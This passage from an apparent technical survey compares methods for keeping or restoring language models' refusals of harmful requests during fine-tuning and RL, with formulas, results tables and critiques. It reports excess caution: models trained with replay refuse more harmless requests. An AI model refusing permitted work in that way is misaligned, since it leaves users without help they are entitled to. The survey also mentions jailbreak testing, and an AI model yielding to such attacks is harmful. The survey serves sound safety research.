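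$$\phi(d)=\begin{cases}0 & |d|\le\delta\\ k(d)-k(\delta) & d>\delta\\ k(d)-k(-\delta) & d<-\delta\end{cases}\qquad k(d)=e^{d}-d-1$$

This penalty is called a hinge because it is flat up to a threshold δ and then rises. The team set δ to 0.01, so a token's probability can change by about 1% without penalty. Because the answers come from the earlier policy, the average of $k(d)$ without the threshold estimates a forward KL divergence, although the paper calls it reverse. It therefore grows quickly when the model stops giving answers it used to give, unlike the usual reference penalty.

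MCPO also gives more weight to prompts that the model answers correctly more than half the time. The table shows the effect of each change separately, measured by the share of problems Qwen3-8B-Base solved in one attempt.

| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| New weights only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
| Hinge penalty only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
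| Both | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty. The 14-billion-parameter model improved too, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The differences are small, each AIME has only 30 problems, and the team reports one result per setting. But both models improved on all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Accuracy on mastered prompts also fluctuated less during training. The results show at least that an anchor doesn't have to slow learning if it doesn't constrain the model on unmastered prompts.

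The penalty has the same weakness as clipping when used to protect a model's original behaviour. It compares each policy with the one before it, so small changes add up. A token whose probability rises by 1% at every update is 2.7 times as likely after 100 updates, yet the penalty is zero throughout. The penalty also covers only prompts in the training set. Liao and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems and did not test safety or abilities outside mathematics. A developer could treat harmful requests that a model reliably refuses as mastered prompts, but would first have to add them to the training data.

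### Holding one direction in place

If a developer knows which behaviour to protect, an anchor can restrict only the part of the model's activity connected with it. Zhu and colleagues designed such a penalty for the Qwen2.5 models that had become less safe after SFT on reasoning traces. At each layer, they calculated a safety direction $\hat s$ from 520 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. It is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of the two kinds of answer, scaled to length 1. The training loss is then

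$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big((h_\ell-h_{0,\ell})\cdot\hat s_\ell\big)^2$$

where $h_\ell$ and $h_{0,\ell}$ are the activations of the current and starting models at layer $\ell$, $M$ is the set of layers under the penalty and γ is its strength, which the team set to 0.5. A change at right angles to the safety direction costs nothing.

| Model | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
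|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% |
| 3B, ordinary SFT | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% |
| 3B, SFT with the penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| 7B, before training | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| 7B, ordinary SFT | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 7B, SFT with the penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% |

The penalty returned both models to about their original level of safety. But ordinary SFT had barely improved reasoning, so this was a weak test of whether the penalty permits learning. With the penalty, both models scored lower on GPQA than before training, and only the larger one improved on AIME 2024.

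Choosing the layers was also difficult. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the team first penalised layers 20 to 26. The activations there stayed in place, but those in later layers moved away from refusal as much as before, and harmful answers fell only to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 solved the problem. In the larger model, layers 15 to 19 were enough, and adding four more raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%. The team used HEx-PHI both to help choose the layers and to measure the final result, so that test may somewhat overstate the improvement. SafetyBench is a more independent check.

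The larger model may have become safer mainly by reasoning less. Without the penalty, it wrote extended reasoning in 60% of its replies to harmful requests, and 39% of the replies with extended reasoning were harmful. With the penalty, it wrote extended reasoning in 18% of its replies, and 42% of those were harmful. The smaller model reasoned at length in every reply, and its harmful share fell from 42% to 10% with the penalty. A developer who wants a model to reason before every answer would need the reasoned replies themselves to become safer, as they did in the smaller model.

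Zhu and colleagues' method depends on a reference, because it runs a frozen copy of the starting model on every training example to obtain $h_{0,\ell}$. They describe it as needing no reference policy, and it doesn't use the starting model's output probabilities. They tested it only in SFT on these two models and didn't compare it with a KL penalty or any other defence.

### An anchor also preserves faults

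The purpose of training is sometimes to make a model safer than its starting point, and an anchor then works against it. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found that chat models choose their words more confidently when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply. They used this confidence as the reward in RL, with a reference penalty toward the starting model. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward is

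$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, so confident responses score higher. The method needs prompts but no labels for safe or unsafe answers. The team then attacked the models with 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering a harmful request.

| β | Attacks resisted | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
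| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Fell by 5.6 points in reasoning and 3.7 in programming |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | Maintained |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best of the sweep |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Not the best of the sweep |

Doubling the penalty coefficient β from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the share of successful attacks from 1.7% to 6.4%. With almost no penalty, the model resisted slightly more attacks but lost other abilities, which the team attributes to overfitting to refusals. A moderate penalty was useful here, but only within a narrow range. The main results come from only 30 training steps, so with longer training the stronger penalty might have matched the weaker one. These values of β apply only to this reward and algorithm.

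A penalty preserves a model's bad habits along with its good ones. It holds the model near its old refusals and also near the answers it gave when jailbreaks succeeded. The safety-direction penalty has the same limit because its target is the starting model's position. With this penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model returned to its starting rate of 10.0% harmful answers. With ARMOR, training from a checkpoint after the decline still recovered, but it reached a lower peak than training from the best checkpoint. Because a mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, MCPO can preserve faulty reasoning that reaches the right number.

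### What each anchor requires

| Anchor | Extra computation or storage | Extra prompts | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Starting model's probabilities on each response | None | Starting model |
| Feature-space distance | Starting model's activations | None | Starting model |
| Preventive steering | One vector, under a GPU-hour to calculate | Questions that draw good and evil answers | The vector |
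| Inoculation prompting | Almost none | None | The description of the unwanted trait |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 5% more data and one round of scoring | A pool of harmless instructions and answers | The pool and the models that score it |
| ARMOR | About 25% more sampling, plus the reference's probabilities | None | A recent checkpoint |
| MCPO | Previous policy's probabilities on mastered prompts | None | Previous policy and the answer checker |
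| Safety-direction penalty | Starting model's activations at chosen layers | Harmful requests with refusals and harmful answers | Starting model and the direction |

How much memory an anchor needs depends on how the developer trains the model. Kaczér and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used low-rank adapters, so they could recover the starting model by switching the adapter off instead of storing a second copy, though this required another pass through the network. If RL updates all the weights, a KL penalty and ARMOR both need a separate frozen copy of the starting model, which some developers dropped to save memory. MCPO doesn't need that copy because it compares the model only with a recent policy, but it then has no connection to the original model.

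The choice of prompts may matter more than the anchor's formula. In these experiments, the KL penalty, ARMOR and MCPO all compared models only on the training prompts. The safety-direction penalty also used only harmless reasoning examples during training, yet it reduced harmful answers to other requests. This was possible because the adapter changes every response and the team had already used harmful requests to find the direction. The same approach would not protect a behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

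## What do continual-learning methods add?

Most of the anchors in the previous section compare a model with an earlier version on the prompts in the new training set. Continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks, offers ways to protect old behaviour that don't depend on those prompts. Some limit changes to the weights, some train on stored examples of old tasks, and others average versions of a model. Developers can use these methods to preserve refusals during later training or to restore them in a model that has already lost them, but a method that succeeds at one may fail at the other.

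### From old-task KL to important weights

A small KL divergence on an old task's prompts is enough to protect that task, as the bound in the fourth section showed. A developer who no longer has the prompts can't measure that divergence, but can approximate it from the weights. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights at the end of the old task, and let

$$K(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

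When we expand $K$ around $\tilde\theta$, the constant term is zero because a distribution doesn't diverge from itself. The first derivative is also zero, because $K$ is never negative and so has its minimum there. For a small weight change $\delta$, the second-order term is therefore the first that matters.

The second derivative of $K$ is minus the average second derivative of $\log\pi$. Since probabilities always add up to one, this average equals minus the average of the gradient of $\log\pi$ multiplied by itself. The two minus signs cancel, which gives

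$$K(\tilde\theta+\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For a model with 7 billion weights, $F$ has about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry $F_i$ per weight, and adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

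$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2$$

The entry $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$. The penalty for changing a weight is large if the weight strongly affects old answers and close to zero otherwise.

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and the log-odds of "yes" are $w_1+w_2$ on a new prompt and $3w_1+w_2$ on an old one. With $w_1=1.1$ and $w_2=-1.1$, it answers "yes" half the time on the new prompt and 90% of the time on the old one, where "yes" is correct. Training has to lower the log-odds on the new prompt by 1. In a yes-or-no model, $F_i$ is $p(1-p)$ times the square of the weight's coefficient, so on the old prompt it is 0.81 for $w_1$ and 0.09 for $w_2$.

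| Solution | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | "Yes," new prompt | "Yes," old prompt | EWC penalty (λ = 1) | True KL on old prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 55% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Smallest EWC penalty | −0.1 | −0.9 | 27% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Full Fisher matrix | +0.5 | −1.5 | 27% | 90% | 0.20 | 0 |

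The ordinary gradient changes both weights equally and causes a 35-point drop on the old prompt. EWC shifts most of the change to the less important weight, which halves the drop to 17 points. In the last row, the two changes cancel on the old prompt, so there is no drop. The full matrix captures this cancellation in its off-diagonal entries. EWC discards those entries, so its penalty for the harmless solution is five times its penalty for the one that loses 17 points.

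EWC needs old data once, to calculate each weight's importance. After that, it stores two numbers per protected weight, the old value and the importance. A frozen reference takes half that space, but training has to run it on every response. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies two versions of this kind of penalty to low-rank adapters. Online EWC calculates importance from gradients after each task, while Synaptic Intelligence estimates it from the path the weights took during training. In an adapter, each importance applies to an entry of the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. Many pairs of $B$ and $A$ have the same product, so an entry's importance depends on which pair training produced.

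### Six methods tested on refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They gave the base version of Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it with low-rank adapters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), on labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), or on programming. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully, averaged over three test sets, followed by its accuracy on the new task.

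| Method | GSM8K: harmful; accuracy | SST2: harmful; accuracy | Code: harmful; accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0%; 24.8% | 6.2%; 95.4% | 46.4%; 20.7% |
| EWC (weight penalty) | 44.8%; 23.8% | 1.6%; 92.2% | 8.7%; 8.5% |
| LwF (activation penalty) | 2.7%; 20.4% | 2.1%; 94.5% | 4.3%; 18.9% |
| Refresh (replay) | 0.2%; 22.0% | 0.2%; 87.3% | 0.0%; 20.1% |
| DER (replay with stored outputs) | 0.5%; 22.0% | 0.7%; 94.4% | 0.5%; 18.9% |
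| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 0.9%; 22.6% | 1.6%; 95.4% | 0.4%; 20.7% |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0%; 22.8% | 2.2%; 90.4% | 9.3%; 14.6% |

EWC gave the weakest protection after training on mathematics, and after training on programming it reduced the new skill by more than half. The two-weight example suggests how both can happen, since a diagonal penalty can allow a harmful change while blocking a harmless one. Small differences in GSM8K accuracy mean little because the test had only 500 questions and a standard error of almost two points.

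Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no old examples. It penalises changes in the last layer's activations on the new task's prompts, so it is an explicit anchor like those in the previous section. Kaczér and colleagues found almost no effect from a similar penalty on activations, but in Alssum and colleagues' experiments LwF cut harmful answers after training on mathematics from 66.0% to 2.7%. This supports the suspicion that Kaczér and colleagues' penalty was too weak. LwF failed when harmful examples made up 20% of the customer's mathematics data, and 55.6% of the model's answers were harmful.

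All of these runs used SFT. The safety training was also a single short stage on a base model, which may be easier to undo than the longer safety training of a released chat model.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo and colleagues wanted EWC's protection in RL without the cost of calculating importances, which takes extra gradient calculations on answers to old prompts. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates importance from how far each weight moved. At the end of a task, the training program compares the weights with those from before the task. In each weight matrix, it marks a fixed fraction of the weights, those that moved furthest, and adds them to a growing set $S$. During the next task, it adds this penalty to the RL loss:

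$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big|\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i\big|$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the checkpoint from the end of the previous task. The developer has to store that checkpoint and one bit per weight, but no old data.

The argument for using movement starts from the fact that a weight with large gradients tends to travel further. Under simplifying assumptions, the team derives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{movement of weight } i)^2\big]=\eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_i\,F_i$$

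where η is the learning rate, $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared advantage, and $C_i$ depends on how consistently the reward pushes the weight and how noisy its gradient is. If $C_i$ is about the same for every weight, ranking weights by movement is the same as ranking them by importance. In the two-weight example, $w_1$ is nine times as important as $w_2$, so it should move three times as far. If $C_i$ were more than nine times larger for $w_2$, the method would mark the wrong weight. The team shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that a good share of the important weights have a large $C_i$.

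The derivation also treats each update as proportional to the gradient, but AdamW divides a weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights of very different importance can move by similar amounts. The ablations are therefore better evidence for the proxy than the proof is. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's average accuracy on the team's five tasks.

| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
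|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO with a random set of weights | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| CPO with a squared penalty | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

CPO learned as much as GSPO and lost only 2.4 points by the end, while GSPO lost 14.1. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size barely helped, so how much a weight moves does help identify which weights matter. More than half of CPO's 11.4-point lead over GSPO comes from the grid-route task, where scores varied widely between methods in the team's earlier comparisons. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 6.6 points. CPO also ranked first at 2 and 8 billion parameters.

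Luo and colleagues attribute the squared penalty's failure to the many small changes it allows. Its pull is proportional to the size of the change, while the pull of an absolute penalty is constant. With the same λ, the squared penalty pulls 500 times more weakly at a change of 0.001. The experiment therefore compares the two penalties fairly only if λ is chosen well for each.

On the eleven general tests described in the fourth section, CPO raised the model's average from 59.5 to 64.3, whereas GRPO and GSPO lowered it. But the model's RealworldQA score still fell by 19 points with CPO. CPO has no marked weights during the first task, so it doesn't yet protect anything the model learned earlier, including its refusals. A developer with checkpoints from before and after safety training could mark the weights that changed most between them. The CPO experiments didn't include this step or any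 safety tests.

### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old data into new training. InstructGPT, an early example for language models, mixed pretraining text into its RL updates, which helped reading comprehension more than a stronger reference penalty did. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that replay and introducing the new material earlier in training both significantly reduce forgetting, measured as loss on general text. A model with lower loss on general text can still lose its refusals, because refusals make up very little of that text.

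To protect refusals directly, Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples for the runs on mathematics and film reviews and 500 for the programming run, 5% of the new data in each case. Their most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). For each stored request $x$, it also keeps the safe model's logits $z$, the raw scores from which a model calculates token probabilities, and trains on

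$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits. This works much like a reference penalty on harmful requests, with stored outputs in place of a frozen model. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the logits for a 100-token refusal take 6.4 MB at two bytes each. For 250 refusals that comes to 1.6 GB, compared with about 14 GB for a copy of the model.

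DER also remained effective when some of the new data were harmful, as the next table shows for GSM8K. The researchers replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful requests and answers.

| Harmful share of the new data | SFT, harmful answers | DER, harmful answers | LwF, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
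| 30% | 84.8% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

Storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised the rate of harmful answers at the 10% level only from 2.3% to 3.5%. After training on GSM8K, DER cut harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

Some of this safety is excess caution. At the 10% level, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary SFT. Replay was also much less effective when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca data mixed with refusals. The two studies differ in model, data and method, and Alssum and colleagues had an advantage because their stored examples came from the same dataset as the safety training.

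Kaczér and colleagues found that selected harmless examples can prevent emergent misalignment. However, replay protects refusals only if the stored data include some refusals. In RL, a developer could add harmful requests to the prompts and reward refusals, or apply DER's penalty alongside the reward, but Alssum and colleagues did not test either approach.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

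Gradient projection uses stored examples without training the model to reproduce them. In the version that Alssum's team tested, Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM), the program calculates the gradient $g$ for the new task and the gradient $s$ for the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, so that $g\cdot s$ is negative, it replaces $g$ with

$$g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

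If $g$ is (3, −1) and $s$ is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). A-GEM removes the part of the update that would have raised the loss on the safety examples and leaves the rest unchanged. This explains why it reduced task performance so little in the comparison above, where it matched ordinary SFT on film reviews and code while keeping harmful answers below 2% on all three tasks.

Gradient projection, the method A-GEM uses, guarantees only that small steps won't raise the average loss on the stored examples. It uses the first-order term of that loss, which isn't zero unless the model already fits the stored answers perfectly, and it ignores curvature. EWC uses the second-order term in the expansion of the KL divergence between the old and new models, because the first-order term is zero at the old weights. When 10% of the new data were harmful, the rate of harmful answers under A-GEM rose to between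 6.8% and 16.6%. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the safety objective and the objective of fitting the new data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection for the opposite purpose, to protect general abilities while a model goes through safety training. Their method, OGPSA, calculates one gradient for each of several small datasets on abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness. It converts these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions $U$ and removes everything in the safety gradient that lies along them:

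$$\tilde g=g-U\,(U^{\top}g)$$

Unlike A-GEM, OGPSA removes this part even when it would have helped the old abilities. OGPSA recalculates the directions every few steps because they go out of date as the model changes. Each direction takes as much memory as one copy of the trainable weights.

After SFT and then DPO on safety data, OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That average combines safety with truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it does not measure retention alone. The method could in principle protect refusals during training on mathematics if the small datasets contained refusals, but the experiments tested only whether it protects ability during safety training.

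### Averaging the weights

A simpler approach is to let training finish and then average the result with the starting model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}$$

The developer needs only the two checkpoints and can try many values of $a$ without further training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many methods for limiting the loss of abilities during RLHF and found averaging the checkpoints particularly effective. It then let the ratio differ between parts of the network and chose the ratios to maximize reward. This improved the balance between reward and forgetting for OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B across several RLHF algorithms.

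In a model as simple as the two-weight example, averaging is no better than stopping early. With weights halfway between their starting values and those reached by ordinary training, "yes" has a probability of 38% on the new prompt and 77% on the old one, so the model has kept more of the old answer only by learning less of the new one. Any further benefit in a real network must come from its nonlinearity. The 2023 paper suggests that the averaged model combines more varied internal features, which can help with both the old tasks and the new one.

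A more recent method, MagMax, merges models after a series of training stages. For each weight, it calculates the total change from the base model after each stage and keeps the change that is largest in magnitude. If a weight's change is −0.03 after safety training and +0.01 after the next task, MagMax uses −0.03, multiplied by a common scaling factor. Like CPO, it treats large changes as important. In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, MagMax reduced harmful answers after mathematics training from 66.0% to 16.0%, a much smaller reduction than that of methods that used stored safety examples, and lowered the programming score by six points. Because MagMax chooses each weight separately, it can also combine parts of two solutions that each work only as a whole, such as the cancelling changes in the last row of the two-weight table.

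### Learning from a better-informed copy

The methods so far all limit the damage from a given set of training answers, whereas self-distillation changes the answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert demonstrations, as SFT does, but uses the model itself as a teacher. The teacher is given the question and a demonstration, while the student gets only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's, without needing a reward.

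The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher is a moving reference with a demonstration in its prompt. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without demonstrations and all of them with one. The team measured its divergence from the original model as 0.68 nats when it acted as the teacher and 1.26 nats after SFT. If the 42% is an average over samples, 0.68 nats can't be the divergence of whole responses, because the projection argument in the third section shows that any policy that is always right must be at least 0.87 nats from the original model. The 0.68 figure may be a different kind of average, and the ratio between the two divergences is more useful than either value.

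In the main experiment, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SFT, each skill declined as soon as the next stage began. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills and its scores on six general benchmarks. SFT may have done somewhat worse than necessary, since the team chose each method's settings for the best score on the new task, not for retention. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate can affect forgetting more than the source of the responses does.

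Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points better with a 7-billion one and seven points better with a 14-billion one. It took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. Self-distillation can also preserve a style of reasoning that the demonstrations lack. SFT on medical answers without written reasoning lowered OLMo 3 7B Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. Self-distillation on the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by 9%.

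Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains, and they didn't measure refusals. Their student model sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, so they excluded the first few tokens of each response from the loss. Refusals seem to depend most on these early tokens. Excluding them might protect refusals during harmless training, but it would also make refusals harder to teach.

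### Restoring refusals with an anchored search

Two teams have used related methods on reasoning models that were already unsafe. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, with evolution strategies. This technique creates slightly different copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. Like RL, it uses a reward, but it calculates no gradients, so it needs little more memory than running the model.

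Evolution strategies can cause a lot of drift. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that they moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO over the same number of updates. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, attribute this mainly to a random walk. Most directions in the weights hardly affect the reward, so movement along them is pure noise. After $T$ updates with step size α and a population of $N$, the expected squared distance of a model with $d$ weights is

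$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

The experiments fit this account. When the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, its average score on other tasks fell by 5.2 points with a population of 30 and by 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. Some of the scores that fell recovered later in the same run, as we'd expect if the model was wandering and hadn't permanently lost the ability.

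Larger populations cost more computation, so Schweighofer and colleagues proposed anchored weight decay, which pulls every weight back toward its starting value at each update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the direction estimated from the population. This has the same effect as an EWC penalty in which every weight is equally important, so it needs the starting weights but no old data. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, the random walk no longer grows with $T$. The pull balances the noise at an expected squared distance of about $\alpha/(2\lambda N)$ per weight.

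For VibeThinker, Latif and colleagues used 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the model's reasoning and answers. They removed the system prompt for the final test, which used eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe responses | MATH-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before safety training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
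| Evolution strategies without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with the anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored model came close to the 10.5% that the team measured for Qwen2.5-3B, but it gave one more wrong answer out of 200 in mathematics. The two runs with evolution strategies differed only in the anchor, which accounted for 3.8 points of the improvement (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). GRPO used different prompts and a different amount of sampling, so its results don't show which algorithm is better.

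A pull toward an unsafe starting model made the result safer, which is surprising because the anchors in the previous section preserved a model's faults. A likely explanation is that with 30 prompts and a population of 30, most of the movement was noise, and the anchor removed more noise than useful learning. The team tested one run per setting, had already used the test prompts in exploratory runs, and used the same judge for training and testing. They also did not measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests more often.

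### Restoring refusals from the model's own answers

ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues, restores safety with a form of self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful request with an added instruction telling it that the request is harmful and to refuse, and it receives harmless requests without the instruction. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. The developer stores one fixed dataset of the model's own responses and needs no stronger teacher.

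| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |

ThinkSafe depends on the added instruction. The team also tried leaving it out and keeping a prompt only when all five of the model's responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes that filter about 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well. After Qwen3-8B was trained on this data, the average of its three harmful-answer rates and its needless-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. With ThinkSafe, the average fell to 4.5%.

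ThinkSafe assumes that the model can still recognise harm and refuse when told to. This may be why the DeepSeek model improved less, since it was derived from a mathematics model that had little safety training to recover. The results may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues used the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compare ThinkSafe with GRPO, which rewarded safe responses, and with self-distillation on responses the student wrote during training. The safety average is the one described above, where lower is better.

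| Method | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with forward KL on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

The method in the last row uses a reference policy again. On harmless requests, the model learns to match the frozen copy's full probabilities instead of just its sampled text. This improved both averages and took less than half an hour longer. Unlike the usual reference penalty, this method applies forward KL on prompts the developer chose for the abilities they represent.

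### Storage requirements and gaps in testing

Restoration has the advantage that developers can use it after a problem appears, but they have to detect the problem first. Neither team tested whether the restored refusals survive another round of training on mathematics or code. For preservation, the main gap is evidence from RL. The methods that protected refusals best have been tested only with SFT, and CPO, which Luo's team designed for RL, has no safety results.

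| Method | What the developer stores | What it protects | Safety results | Results with a reward | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and their importances | Answers to old prompts, approximately | Weak preservation | None | 7B |
| CPO | Last checkpoint and a mask | Weights that moved most on earlier tasks | None | Yes, RL on images and text | 8B |
| Anchored weight decay | Starting weights | All weights equally | Restoration | Yes, evolution strategies | 3B |
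| Replay | Old examples, with logits for DER | Behaviour in those examples | Strong preservation | Abilities only, in InstructGPT | 7B for safety |
| Gradient projection | Old examples and their gradients | Loss on those examples | Strong preservation with harmless data | None | 8B |
| Weight averaging | Two or more checkpoints | A compromise between the checkpoints | Partial preservation with MagMax | Abilities only, after RLHF | 7B |
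| Self-distillation | Demonstrations and an averaged copy of the model | General abilities and earlier skills | None | None | 14B |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own filtered responses | Reasoning, while restoring refusals | Restoration | None; GRPO was a comparison | 8B |
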